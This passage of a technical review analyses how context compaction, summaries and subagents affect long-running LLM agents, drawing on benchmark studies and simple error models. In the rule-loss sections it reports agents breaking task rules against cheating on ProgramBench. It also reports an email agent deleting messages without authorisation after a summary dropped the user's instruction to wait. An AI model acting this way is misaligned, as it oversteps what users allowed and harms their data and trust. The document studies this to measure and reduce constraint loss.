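But the gain probably came mostly from extra room in the context window rather than fewer errors per step. In 102 of the 200 runs without compaction, the model used up the rest of the window while reasoning about a single step. The history itself outgrew the window in only two runs. Compaction left more room for reasoning by shortening the history. When VG and PS limited each run to 60 turns or 45 minutes, the benefit disappeared because writing a summary typically took more than two and a half minutes.

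### Compaction with a limited number of actions

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much larger losses in *CompAct-Bench*. They selected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts with its full history: 79 web searches from BrowseComp, 96 software bugs from SWE-bench and 25 office-style tasks from an internal benchmark. They stopped one successful run of each task after 25%, 50% or 75% of its actions and had a model compress the history to about a tenth of its length. A fixed agent then continued from the same environment with the original task and the compressed history.

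Twelve models were each tested as the writer of the compressed history. The agent completed 68.5% of the tasks with the best writer, Claude Opus 5, and an average of 56.7% across all twelve. With Opus 5, it completed 81.2% of the coding tasks, 62.0% of the search tasks and 40.0% of the office tasks.

These figures do not show how much compaction reduced performance, because there was no full-history control. The agent could take only as many further actions as the original run had needed, and over 90% of failures in each category occurred because it used them all. A second run with the full history would sometimes need more actions than the first too, so 100% is not the right baseline. Chen and colleagues show that the agent could solve each task repeatedly, but not that it could do so from the stopping point within this limit.

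The compression was also severe for the coding tasks. Their histories averaged only 2,300 to 5,500 tokens at the stopping points, so the agent continued from a few hundred tokens of notes. Histories this short probably cause little long-context degradation, so compacting them would bring little benefit and could discard information the agent needed.

A comparison with agents that received no history is more informative because the limit on actions was the same. The table gives the share of tasks completed, with results for compressed histories averaged over the twelve models.

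| What the agent continued from | Stopped at 25% | Stopped at 50% | Stopped at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: original files, no history | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Coding: current files, no history | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding: current files and compressed history | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
| Search: no history | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Search: compressed history | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |

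In coding, the files alone preserved most of the progress. The compressed history added about 14 points at the two later stages and nothing at the first. In search, it added between 26 and 27 points at every stage, but success still fell from 52.9% to 34.6% as more of the progress depended on that history. Belcak and colleagues found the same pattern, with FRAMES the only benchmark on which their agents lost accuracy at every limit. A reset is safer when the agent can check its work in the environment.

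The limit on actions may also explain why the two studies look so different. Among failed runs, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work if the compressed history lacked an important fact. In CompAct-Bench, such repetition can use up the remaining actions. An agent with actions to spare can find the fact again, and its task score won't reflect the loss.

There are signs of such extra work in the other study. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT 5.6 Sol scored almost the same at the 16,000-token limit as with its full history, but it produced 5.3 million output tokens instead of 3.1 million. The summaries account for some of the increase, and Claude Opus 4.5's output didn't grow.

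### What an unchanged score can mean

An equal score with and without compaction has three possible explanations. The error rate may not have been rising, so compaction had nothing to restore. It may have been rising only in a few long runs, where compaction made it constant again without changing the average score much. Or it may have been rising in most runs, with compaction causing about as many failures as it prevented.

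The first account is plausible for strong models at the lengths Belcak and colleagues tested. They also gave the models questions about document sets averaging about 100,000 tokens. GPT 5.6 Sol answered 82% correctly with all the text in its context, and 83% when it searched the files and read only selected passages. Searching raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 65% to between 80% and 84%. Long contexts therefore seem to reduce accuracy more for Claude Opus 4.5, the older model, although searching also gave both models more chances to work on each question.

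Overall benchmark scores make it easy to miss a restored constant error rate when it affects only a few runs. If only 10% of runs are long enough for the error rate to rise, and compaction increases success in those runs from 50% to 70%, the overall score rises by 2 percentage points, which is too small to detect reliably on most of these benchmarks. VG and PS avoided this problem by analyzing long runs separately.

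Li and colleagues tested summaries on competition mathematics and found that losses offset most of the gains. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model summarized its reasoning 12 times per problem and then continued. Its answer changed from wrong to right after 1,486 summaries and from right to wrong after 1,009, though some of these changes would have happened with further reasoning alone. Skipping the summary whenever the answer was already right would have raised accuracy from 41.4% to 52.9%, but an agent can't follow this rule because it doesn't have the correct answers to check against.

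The hazard model from the theory shows how exact the cancellation can be, and why short tasks are a poor guide to long ones. Suppose two agents both reset every ten steps. The first has a constant hazard of 0.445% per step and loses nothing when it resets. The second has a hazard that starts at 0.2% and rises by 0.01 percentage points per step, and each of its resets has a 2.5% chance of ruining the task.

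| Steps in the task | Agent 1, full history | Agent 1, resets | Agent 2, full history | Agent 2, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 200 | 41% | 41% | 9% | 38% |

These two agents would get indistinguishable scores on a benchmark with 50-step tasks, and resets would appear to make no difference to either. But on 200-step tasks, resets quadruple the second agent's success rate.

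Flat results across thresholds are ambiguous for a similar reason. In the theoretical model, small changes to the interval between resets have little effect on success when the interval is near its best value. The thresholds that Salle and colleagues tested differ by a factor of about 2.4. If the interval varied by the same factor around its best value, the combined hazard from rising errors and resets would grow by only about 10% at either end. In the earlier example with a 5% loss per reset, success on a 200-step task would fall from about 37% to 35%. A few runs per setting can't detect such a difference, so Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could have flat curves even if their error rates were rising and their resets caused losses.

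### Testing the same step before and after a reset

Researchers could separate these accounts by giving the agent the same step in different contexts. In the web shop, suppose that twenty similar pages all need the same change to their tax calculation. The researchers shuffle the pages for each run, so that late pages are no harder on average than early ones. At chosen points, they save the files and have the agent edit one page from four different starting points:

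- **Full history:** the agent has everything up to that point, including its mistakes.
- **Actual reset:** it has the task and the note it wrote itself.
- **Corrected reset:** it has the same note after the researchers have fixed every error and filled every relevant gap.
- **Fresh context:** it has only the task, the correct facts for this page and the files it needs.

The researchers check each edit with a test they wrote in advance. They must also repair any damage to the relevant files before the agent starts, or a mistake from an earlier step would count as a new one.

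The error rate with a fresh context is the baseline. The difference between the full-history error rate and this baseline is the total rise, and the difference between the corrected-reset error rate and the baseline is the part of the rise that remains even with perfect notes. The difference between the two resets measures the harm from errors and omissions in the carried state.

Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time in a fresh context, 3% with its full history, 1.5% after a reset with corrected notes and 3% after a reset with its own notes. Comparing only the full history with the actual reset would show no effect, even though a reset with corrected notes would remove three quarters of the rise in failures. Because flaws in the agent's notes cancel that gain, the remedy would be to improve the notes or check them against the files rather than change the reset threshold.

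Repeating the measurement after the first, fifth and twentieth reset would show whether the error rate levels off. If the rate after actual resets keeps climbing while the rate after corrected resets stays flat, errors are accumulating in the notes.

Two studies have already used parts of this design. Chen and colleagues rebuild an agent's environment by replaying its recorded actions, which lets them start several contexts from the same point, but they score the rest of the task instead of the next step. VG and PS looked at the next step after replaying 24 recorded points at which an agent was stuck in a loop. A briefing raised the share of attempts that made progress from 26% to 47% (p = 0.012). This suggests that a briefing can help stuck agents, but VG and PS don't report a baseline for how often an agent in a fresh context with correct inputs would have made progress.

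The test would need many attempts, because errors on single steps are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 independent attempts in each context. For a rise from 1% to 3%, about 760 would be enough. Attempts from the same saved point share the same notes and aren't fully independent, so researchers would have to spread them over many runs. But each attempt is only one step, so it takes far less time than another run of several hours.

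## What summaries drop, and how losses grow over repeated compaction

Benchmark scores barely change when summaries drop rules, so researchers have to compare summaries with the histories they replace to find out what compaction removes. In these comparisons, summaries usually keep the task and the next steps but often lose rules about how to do the work. Some loss is unavoidable, whichever model writes the summary.

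### Why a summary must lose something

There are far more possible long histories than short summaries, so some different histories must end in the same summary. *KVMEM* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model which sees only the summary can't answer questions that depend on which of those histories happened. Suppose that in one history the web shop's owner told the agent to leave the refund code alone, and in another the owner never mentioned refunds. If both summaries read "shipping tax removed in `invoice.py`, checkout page still to do", the next agent can't tell whether the owner put the refund code off limits.

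Losing information in a summary is harmless if no later step depends on it, but the model has to select what to keep before it is clear what later steps will need.

Tirmazi and colleagues describe this problem as a game between a compaction algorithm and an adversary. The adversary first picks a set of items, such as facts, error messages and instructions. The algorithm compacts them into a context of limited size, and only then receives a question it must answer from that context alone. In the selection version, the algorithm can only keep or drop whole items, as a sliding window does. In the generation version, it can write anything that fits, as a model does when it summarizes.

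Their main theorem equates the generation game with a well-studied problem about messages. Alice knows only the items, Bob knows only the question, and Alice may send Bob one message. The shortest summary that achieves a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that lets Bob achieve it. Known lower limits on message length therefore apply to every summary, however capable the model. The theorem is less informative about what is achievable, because a short summary may exist that no model could write or interpret.

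For example, suppose an agent has recorded the 1,000 outside packages that a program uses, out of a million that exist. Later the user asks whether any of the 1,000 is on a list of packages with known security flaws. Because the list could name any package, the summary has to identify the exact set of 1,000, which takes at least about 10,000 bits. If the agent had known the list before compaction, one bit for yes or no would have been enough.

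Writing new text can take less space than selecting items to keep. If there are 1,024 possible items, naming one takes 10 bits. A written summary can record any subset in 1,024 bits, using one bit per possible item to mark whether it is present. An algorithm that can only keep items needs room for 10,240 bits, because all of them might be present.

Deployed systems can fall well short of these limits. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service, running Claude Opus 4.8, a list of 15,000 web addresses and told it that the summary would be used only to check whether a given address was on the list. After compaction, the model answered 50.5% to 55.5% of questions wrongly, no better than guessing. With the full list in context, it answered only 2% wrongly.

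The summaries contained about 14,000 bits, slightly less than one bit per address. At that size, even an ideal method would get about a quarter of the answers wrong, and an error rate of 1% would require a summary about six times as long. The model also wasted some of this limited space by describing the list in general terms. Many agents need to remember a few strings exactly, though rarely 15,000 arbitrary ones.

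The theory covers only one compaction and leaves open how fast errors grow over several.

### Rules missing from coding agents' summaries

On ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds an existing program, the user's first message contains three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, each summary replaced this message along with the rest of the history, so a rule survived only if the summary restated it. The summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist.

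| Summary in the run | Average number of rules missing, out of 3 | Share of rules still present |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 69% |
| 10th | 1.93 | 36% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% |

A language model judged which rules each summary contained. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries, and in most disagreements the model had counted a rule as present when the researcher had not, so the true losses may be slightly higher.

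After ten summaries, 36% of the rules were left. If every summary had lost 31% of the remaining rules, as the first one did, only about 3% would have been left, so the risk of loss isn't the same for every rule at every compaction. Losses may be concentrated in the first few summaries, or some models may keep rules much better than others. The models do differ in how many of the three rules their summaries left out, with averages of 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

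Such differences alone can produce a curve like this. If half of the rules had a 58% chance of being lost at each compaction and the other half had a 4% chance, 69% would remain after the first summary, 33% after the tenth and 15% after the thirtieth. The real averages are harder to interpret because the mix of models also changes. The GPT models compacted far more often than Opus 4.6, so they make up a larger share of the runs that reach a thirtieth summary. Part of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65 may therefore come from this shift rather than from further losses within each run.

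Once a summary drops a rule, nothing later in the run restores it. In the repair model, the chance of repair is close to zero, so the share of lost rules can only grow. A program that resends the user's original message after each compaction would restore all three rules.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of developers' real work with coding agents. They used a model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied, and to check whether the next summary preserved each one. The model rated 81% as preserved, while a second model from a different family rated 75.5% as preserved.

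The summaries dropped 6.2% of the 96 feature requirements, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of the limits on scope, such as leaving a certain file alone. The second judge found the same gap. These rates are imprecise, since there were only 39 instructions about how to work, but the gap is large.

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without the rules, though perhaps not correctly. Omitted rules are also harder to recover from the environment than omitted goals. An agent can often work out what the user wanted from a half-built feature in the code, but a file that the user declared off limits looks like any other file.

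### Why another audit found only 17% preserved

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much heavier losses in *Lost in Context Compaction*. The compaction methods they tested kept an average of only 17% of side constraints, which are instructions that govern how an agent does a task without being part of its goal, such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm".

Their main tests were harder than a typical coding session. The researchers added one constraint to the first message of a history of about 100,000 tokens and never repeated it. They built the chat histories by joining an average of 128 separate conversations, so a model could easily assume that an instruction from the first one no longer applied. Constraints placed nearer the end generally survived more often, and on one set of tool-using histories, retention reached about 90% with histories of only 10,000 tokens.

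The kind of constraint also explains part of the gap. More than a third of the constraints in the real sessions were feature requirements, which summaries rarely drop, and Wang and colleagues tested none of these. But instructions about how to work and limits on scope still survived about 64% of the time in the real sessions, so the kind of constraint can't explain the whole gap.

Wang and colleagues also found losses when the constraints were not artificially placed. They tested 126 constraints that people had written in real bug reports, using the long histories of the coding agents that worked on those reports. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints.

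The model that writes the summary probably matters most. This study used mostly open models of modest size, and two of its methods, which only delete text, kept almost no constraints. GPT-5.4-mini kept from 6.7% to 98% of them, depending on the histories and the prompt. On ProgramBench, the average summary by Claude Opus 4.6 contained 83% of the rules, while the average one by GPT-5.3-Codex contained only 9%. That gap is wider than the one between the two audits, so neither 17% nor 81% is a reliable general rate for compaction.

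Users can make a summary slightly more likely to keep an instruction by stressing it. With one of the two summary prompts tested, adding "This is an important constraint:" raised gpt-oss-120b's retention from 9% to 22% on the tool-using histories. Repeating the instruction also helped, up to a point. A summary prompt aimed at side constraints improved retention too, but retention stayed below 40% on the chat histories.

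Storing the constraints outside the summary was far more effective. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any constraint to a separate list, and attach the list to the compacted context. The lists contained 90% to 95% of the constraints. On two-choice questions about what to do next, the share of answers that followed the constraint rose from about 54% to 93–96%.

Repeated compaction shouldn't degrade such a list, because the model never rewrites it, but Wang and colleagues tested only single compactions. The list preserves what users write, but not what the agent discovers, such as how `tax.py` stores its rates.

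### Whether agents break the rules they lose

A missing rule does harm only if the agent then breaks it. When Salle and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on ProgramBench, it first broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 runs with violations, typically within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps. Missing rules therefore didn't start the cheating in those 10 runs. Salle and colleagues say in the main text that cheating began before the first compaction, but according to their appendix, this is true only of Opus 4.6.

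The two GPT models broke rules in 21 runs, and in only one of these runs was the first violation before the first compaction. In 15 of the runs, the agent first broke a rule after a summary omitted it. But these models' summaries omitted most rules nearly every time, so most violations would have followed an omission even if omissions had no effect.

Salle and colleagues therefore compared omitted and restated rules directly. Agents broke an omitted rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a restated rule in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). In the SWE-chat sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 omitted constraints that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). In both comparisons, the odds of a violation were roughly twice as high after an omission, but either difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33 and p = 0.28).

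An experiment by Wang and colleagues provides clearer evidence. They asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it, and a scripted message asked the agent to continue without authorizing any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30.

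The message asking the agent to continue could itself have sounded like permission, so comparing the sessions after compaction with each other is more informative. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the constraint (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary lost it (37%). The sessions weren't fully independent, because the researchers combined 20 random seeds with five wordings of the message. Still, the loss of the constraint appears to have caused most of these deletions.

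The two studies don't conflict. A missing prohibition matters at once when an agent is reviewing an inbox, because it can already delete something, whereas an agent rebuilding a program may go through many compactions without any reason to use the internet.

### Losses over several rounds

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) tracked 20 project constraints through successive summaries. The constraints were unusual decisions, such as a retry limit of 7 instead of 3, and they mentioned each one only once in an 88-turn conversation. They then had a model summarize the conversation, added more work, summarized the summary, and repeated the process.

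| Rounds of compaction | Total compression | Constraints preserved | Share of the previous round's constraints preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 17-fold | 62% | 68% |
| 3 | 31-fold | 46% | 74% |

Unlike on ProgramBench, the losses here weren't concentrated in the first round of compaction. After the third round, the model confidently kept working and violated earlier decisions that the summaries had dropped.

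However, the compression became tighter with each round, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of less space. If the ratios refer to the original 23,000 characters, the third summary had about 740 characters, or 37 for each constraint. A single summary of that length might have lost just as much. Repeated compaction to a constant length would be a better test for agents, which usually have room for several thousand tokens of notes.

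In a separate test, Zahn and Chana compressed 2,000 facts about drugs almost 37-fold in one step. The model then answered 8 of 20 questions correctly and said it no longer had the information for the other 12. The paper's headline claim that compaction destroys 60% of facts is based on these 20 questions. Even the 40% score is surprisingly high, because a 3,000-character summary has room for only about 54 of the facts in their original wording, or under 3%. It is hard to see how 40% could have survived if the questions were a random sample.

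The length of a summary depends on the model as well as on the developer's settings. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) found that summaries by four open models grew far less than the history did. When the history grew from 2,000 tokens to 98,000, the average summary grew from 981 tokens to 3,015, so it fell from 48% of the history's length to 3%. Asking for a very detailed summary made little difference. The slow growth of summaries probably explains much of why Wang and colleagues found better retention in shorter histories, since their compacted contexts also hardly changed in length.

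Earlier compaction should thus lose less each time, but it has to happen more often. Nobody has yet measured the total loss over a long session for different compaction intervals, which a developer would need to know to find the best interval.

Cim and colleagues also summarized the same history ten times with the same prompt. Depending on the model, the standard deviation of summary length was 20% to 34% of the average for histories of 4,000 tokens, and 43% to 172% for histories of 98,000 tokens. Summaries of the longer histories were also less similar in meaning, by a standard measure. Two runs of the same agent that reach the same point can therefore continue with different information after compaction.

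If omissions were independent, two summaries that each miss a fact 30% of the time would both miss it only 9% of the time. But a second summary would add little protection for instructions that models regularly neglect, such as limits on scope. Cim and colleagues don't establish how much two summaries would gain, because the similarity measure can't distinguish whether a fact is missing from one summary or just worded differently.

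### Missing facts and false ones

An agent may notice that a summary has left something out and recover it from the files, but a false statement gives it no reason to look. The available measurements suggest that summaries omit far more than they falsify. In the SWE-chat sessions, summaries contradicted only 3 of the 269 constraints, or about 1%, and left out most of the other 48 that didn't survive.

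In *Slipstream*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a similar balance among failures caused by compaction in web-search and coding agents. About 90% came from omissions, and the rest from false content or a mixture of both. In one coding task, the agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the code broke.

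Zahn and Chana got no wrong answers after compaction, but they asked only 20 questions, so the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. Their model could also answer "I don't know." When Tirmazi and colleagues required a yes or no about each web address, the model wrongly classified 48% of the unrecorded addresses as being on the list in one run and 4% in another. An omission can therefore lead to a false answer if the agent has to act without the missing information.

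Wang and colleagues describe a session in the email experiment in which the summary dropped the instruction to wait and also misstated the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had only asked for suggestions. Repeating the instruction after compaction doesn't correct a false description of the task, which may be why it reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13 instead of to zero.

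None of these studies checks every statement in a summary, so the overall rate of false statements is unknown. Comparing a summary with the history measures only the damage that compaction adds. It can't reveal errors that were already in the history, such as the agent's misreading of `tax.py`, and the next step inherits those too.

### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

Chen and colleagues built Slipstream to catch damaged summaries before the agent depends on them. Normally an agent stops while the model writes a summary, and every later step starts from that summary. With Slipstream, the agent keeps working from the full context while the summary is being written. In that time it completes about two steps on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, and about four on SWE-bench Verified.

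These steps indicate what the agent needed next. A second model call, the judge, checks whether the summary contains the facts and constraints that the steps relied on and whether it supports the same plan. If the summary fails either check, the program repairs that fault with material from the original context. The judge rejected 1.0% to 3.5% of the summaries on BrowseComp and 5.4% to 8.5% on SWE-bench Verified.

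Slipstream beat ordinary compaction in all twelve comparisons, which covered two benchmarks and two open models, with three compaction thresholds per model. It raised success by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 1.3 to 4.6 points on BrowseComp, but the BrowseComp scores imply about 150 questions per setting, so the gains there amount to two to seven questions each. In a test with one model on the coding tasks, letting the agent keep working during compaction without using the judge left success close to that of ordinary compaction, so the gain came from the judge's check.

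Even a low rejection rate can affect many tasks. The default compaction threshold was about a fifth of the average length of a full run, so a task may involve around five compactions. If the judge rejects 7% of summaries, about 30% of such tasks will include at least one repair. These agents compacted at only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens on the coding tasks, and an agent that compacts less often would probably gain less. Chen and colleagues compare Slipstream only with other forms of compaction, so their results don't show whether it recovers the success rate of an agent with its full history.

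The check can detect only faults that matter within the next few steps. On BrowseComp, every observed deviation caused by compaction appeared within two steps, and on SWE-bench Verified, 88% appeared within three. But these figures exclude omissions that hadn't yet affected the agent's behaviour. If the web shop agent spends its next four steps on the checkout page, those steps may not reveal that the summary has lost the instruction about refunds. Summaries drop limits on scope more often than any other constraint, and these limits may go unused for hundreds of steps.

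The check also assumes the agent's next steps are right. Those steps don't depend on the new summary, but they come from the same model and the same history, including any mistakes in it. If the agent has mistaken the tax rates for percentages, its next steps will rely on that mistake, and a summary that repeats it will pass. If a summary gave the correct unit, the judge might reject it and restore the error.

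In the repair model, Slipstream reduces the chance that a compaction corrupts a good state, but it does little to repair a state that is already corrupted. Suppose that 5% of compactions corrupt the state and Slipstream's check prevents 88% of these cases, leaving 0.6%. Without any repair, the share of runs with a corrupted state after twenty compactions would be 11% instead of 64%, but it would continue to rise with further compactions. To stop the rise, the agent would have to check its notes against the user's original message and the files.

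## Subagents, and fresh contexts for every step

A developer can use subagents to keep much of the work out of the main agent's context, instead of cleaning up that context afterwards. If a subagent's brief is correct, its first steps should go wrong only at the baseline rate. When it finishes, its mistakes disappear with its context, except those in its report or the files it changed.

The subagent doesn't necessarily stay at the baseline, though. Like a handoff note, its report comes at the end, when the context is longest.

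### One error and where it goes

Suppose the main agent in the web shop asks a subagent to find every file that reads a tax rate. The subagent first searches the wrong folder, notices, and starts again. That mistake will disappear with the subagent's context when it finishes. But the subagent then overlooks that `receipts.py` gets its rate through a helper function, so it reports eleven files instead of twelve.

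The main agent edits the eleven files and asks a second subagent to write a test for each. The second subagent has a fresh context and makes no errors of its own, so it writes eleven good tests, and they all pass. When the program later compacts the main context, the summary records that the tax code is finished and tested. The wrong count is now in the main context, the second subagent's brief, the test suite and the summary. The only context that contained `receipts.py` is gone, and the main agent has no reason to search again.

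### How much of the work reaches the main agent

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) models how many findings survive this kind of delegation. A finding is any single fact the task needs, such as a test result. An agent that reads b findings passes on each one with probability C/b^δ. C is its chance of passing on a finding when it reads only one, and δ describes how fast that chance falls as the agent divides its attention among more findings.

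If one agent reads all N findings, it uses each with probability C/N^δ, so it uses N × C/N^δ = C·N^(1−δ) of them on average. If there are instead k levels of agents and each agent receives b items from the level below, then N = b^k. A finding reaches the final answer only if it is included in all k summaries, which happens with probability (C/b^δ)^k = C^k/N^δ. The expected number of findings that reach the final answer is C^k·N^(1−δ).

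Smaller contexts don't raise this number, because the small losses from crowding at each level multiply to exactly the loss in one large context. Each extra level also multiplies the number by C, which is at most 1. He estimates that C is 0.571 and δ is 0.34. With those values, a single agent given 100 findings would use about 12, while a main agent with ten subagents would use about 7.

Subagents can also misunderstand their briefs. In 1,012 public runs of multi-agent systems with labelled coordination failures, He estimates that about 6% of briefs led to off-target work. At that rate, an agent that delegates ten times has a 47% chance of at least one such failure. The estimate depends mostly on one system, because the number of briefs hardly varied in most of the others. It may also be too high, since runs that are going badly tend to produce more briefs.

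The value of C is less certain than the formula. It comes from 600 public runs of a research agent, in which 550 searches returned exactly one result. He counted that result as passed on if the agent's next turn contained its address or distinctive words from its title, which happened 57.1% of the time. But a subagent writes its report to pass on what it found, while a searching agent may use its next turn to run another search and come back to the result later.

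Dropping a useless search result isn't an error either, and He acknowledges that such results lower the estimate of C. If half of the ignored results were useless, C would be about 0.73 for the useful ones, and an extra level would lose 27% of findings instead of 43%.

The estimate of δ has a similar problem. He tracked 98,768 web addresses from search results and found that the agent was less likely ever to open an address if its context already contained many others. This held even among addresses that arrived when the agent had a similar number of pages left to open. But an agent that will open only five more pages has to ignore nearly all of 250 addresses, however well it reads its context. So the decline partly reflects competition for a limited number of openings, not only information lost in a crowded context.

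The model is therefore a good reason to expect reports to lose findings, but its constants don't establish how many. The comparison also assumes that both arrangements have enough tokens to read the same N findings. Rereading a short context uses fewer tokens, and He calculates that, for the same number of tokens, a main agent with subagents delivers more than a single agent once the task needs over about 400 findings.

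### Whether reports keep errors out

According to He, the advantage of subagents is that the main agent, whose context lasts for the whole task, reads fewer items that could be wrong. Suppose each item has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the main agent reads 100 findings itself, the chance that its context stays free of errors is 0.98^100, or 13%. If it reads ten reports instead, the chance is 0.98^10, or 82%. The model's best trade-off between this gain and the lost findings is two levels of agents for 100 findings and three for 10,000.

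However, this assumes that a report on ten findings is no more likely to contain an error than a single finding. If subagents passed on everything they read, each report would have a 0.98^10 chance of being free of errors, and all ten would have a 0.98^100 chance, the same 13% as before. With He's constants, only about 26 of the 100 findings get into the ten reports. If wrong findings get in as often as right ones, the main context has a 59% chance of staying free of errors. To reach 82%, subagents would have to recognize and drop about 60% of the wrong findings that would otherwise get in, without adding any errors.

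The model doesn't show whether subagents filter out errors this well, so that has to be tested. The case for using subagents as a refresh step depends on this filtering, because a report that shortens a subagent's conclusions without removing the errors has the same weakness as a summary.

Deployed agents don't seem to use subagents to cope with a full context. An analysis of 8,058 sessions of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, found that only 7.8% of the sessions with tool calls involved a subagent. Each time the accumulated tool output doubled, the odds of a first delegation in the next round fell by 3.1%. Agents that delegated mostly did so early. The decrease could be an artefact, because sessions that run long without a subagent are disproportionately those that would never have used one. But the data show no sign that delegation becomes more likely as the context fills.

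### Models trained to branch and return

Some developers train the model itself to decide when to open a separate context. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, gave a 36-billion-parameter model two extra actions. The model uses "branch" to start a subtask with its own instructions, and "return" to write a message about the outcome. The program then removes the branch's intermediate steps from the context.

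Unlike an ordinary subagent, a branch begins with everything in the main thread up to that point. This makes the model less likely to misunderstand its brief, because it still has the original task and its own plan. But the branch is also exposed to any mistakes and outdated text in the main thread.

Sun and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for solving the whole task and penalizing it for letting the main thread fill up, for doing work in a branch that didn't belong there, and for failed tool calls. None of these penalties depends on whether the returned message is true, so a false message lowers the model's reward only if it leads to a wrong final answer.

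The table shows the share of tasks solved on BrowseComp-Plus, a web-search benchmark with a fixed collection of documents, and on SWE-bench Verified. The summarizing and branching agents had the same budget, with windows of about 32,000 tokens and up to ten summaries or branches.

| Treatment of the history | BrowseComp-Plus, untrained | BrowseComp-Plus, trained | SWE-bench Verified, untrained | SWE-bench Verified, trained |
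|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, up to 327,000 tokens | 47.8% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 57.4% |
| Summaries | 38.6% | 52.7% | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| Branches | 42.0% | 56.7% | 49.2% | 56.4% |
| Branches, trained with the extra penalties | – | 62.0% | – | 58.0% |

Before training, the model scored about six percentage points lower on each benchmark with branching than with its full history. Standard training closed most or all of that gap, and it helped the summarizing agent almost as much. After the same training, the branching agent answered six more of the 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly than the summarizing agent and fixed seven more of the 500 SWE-bench Verified bugs, but both differences could be due to chance. The extra penalties account for more of the final advantage on BrowseComp-Plus. The best branching agent also made nearly twice as many tool calls as the trained agent with its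 full history, so its higher score doesn't imply fewer errors per step.

In *AgentFold*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter web agent to shorten its history without opening a separate branch. On each turn, the agent either condenses the latest step into a short note or merges it with several earlier notes. Its context held only about 7,000 tokens after 100 turns. The agent answered 36.2% of BrowseComp questions correctly.

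This design avoids rewriting the whole summary on every turn. A note stays word for word until the model merges it, so most facts may go through only a few rewrites. But merging can make an error permanent. In one example from Ye and colleagues, a merged note covers five steps and records only that a candidate doesn't meet all the criteria. If that judgement is wrong, the evidence against it is gone. The researchers removed steps in the wrong format and runs with too many failed tool calls from their training data, but these filters don't test whether the notes are accurate.

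### A million steps without an error

A developer can go further and give every step its own context. Belcak and colleagues did this with coding agents, which passed a written description from one action to the next. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) combined fresh contexts with voting on every step.

Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In each call, GPT-4.1 mini received the rules, a procedure for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the positions of all the disks. It replied with one move and the new positions, which the program put into the next prompt.

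For each step, the program collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same, the right answer wins with probability p^k/(p^k + (1−p)^k). With p = 99.9% and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, so the program should solve the whole puzzle 99.9% of the time. With k = 2, it would solve the puzzle about 35% of the time.

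To finish s steps with probability t, the program needs a k of at least ln(t^(−1/s) − 1)/ln((1−p)/p), rounded up. The required k grows only with the logarithm of s. With p = 99.9% and t = 95%, a million steps require k = 3, and a billion would require k = 4.

The program also discarded answers that exceeded 750 tokens or had the wrong format, instead of trying to repair them. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. If c is the cost of one answer and v is the share of answers the program accepts, the expected total cost is about csk/(v(2p−1)). For p = 99.9% and few rejections, this comes to the cost of just over three answers per step.

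Assigning several steps to each call makes voting more expensive, because two answers agree only if every step in them agrees. Compared with single-step calls, using m steps per call multiplies the total cost by 1/p^(m−1). At p = 99%, the whole task would cost 2.7 times as much with 100-step calls and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000-step calls. The formula assumes that p doesn't fall within a call, so this penalty is separate from any harm that a growing context does.

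The system solved the puzzle without a single error. In separate tests, the error rate per step stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. This would be expected if errors depend only on the current prompt, because the prompts contain no history and have similar lengths. Fresh contexts keep the error rate constant here, and voting brings it far below that of a single answer.

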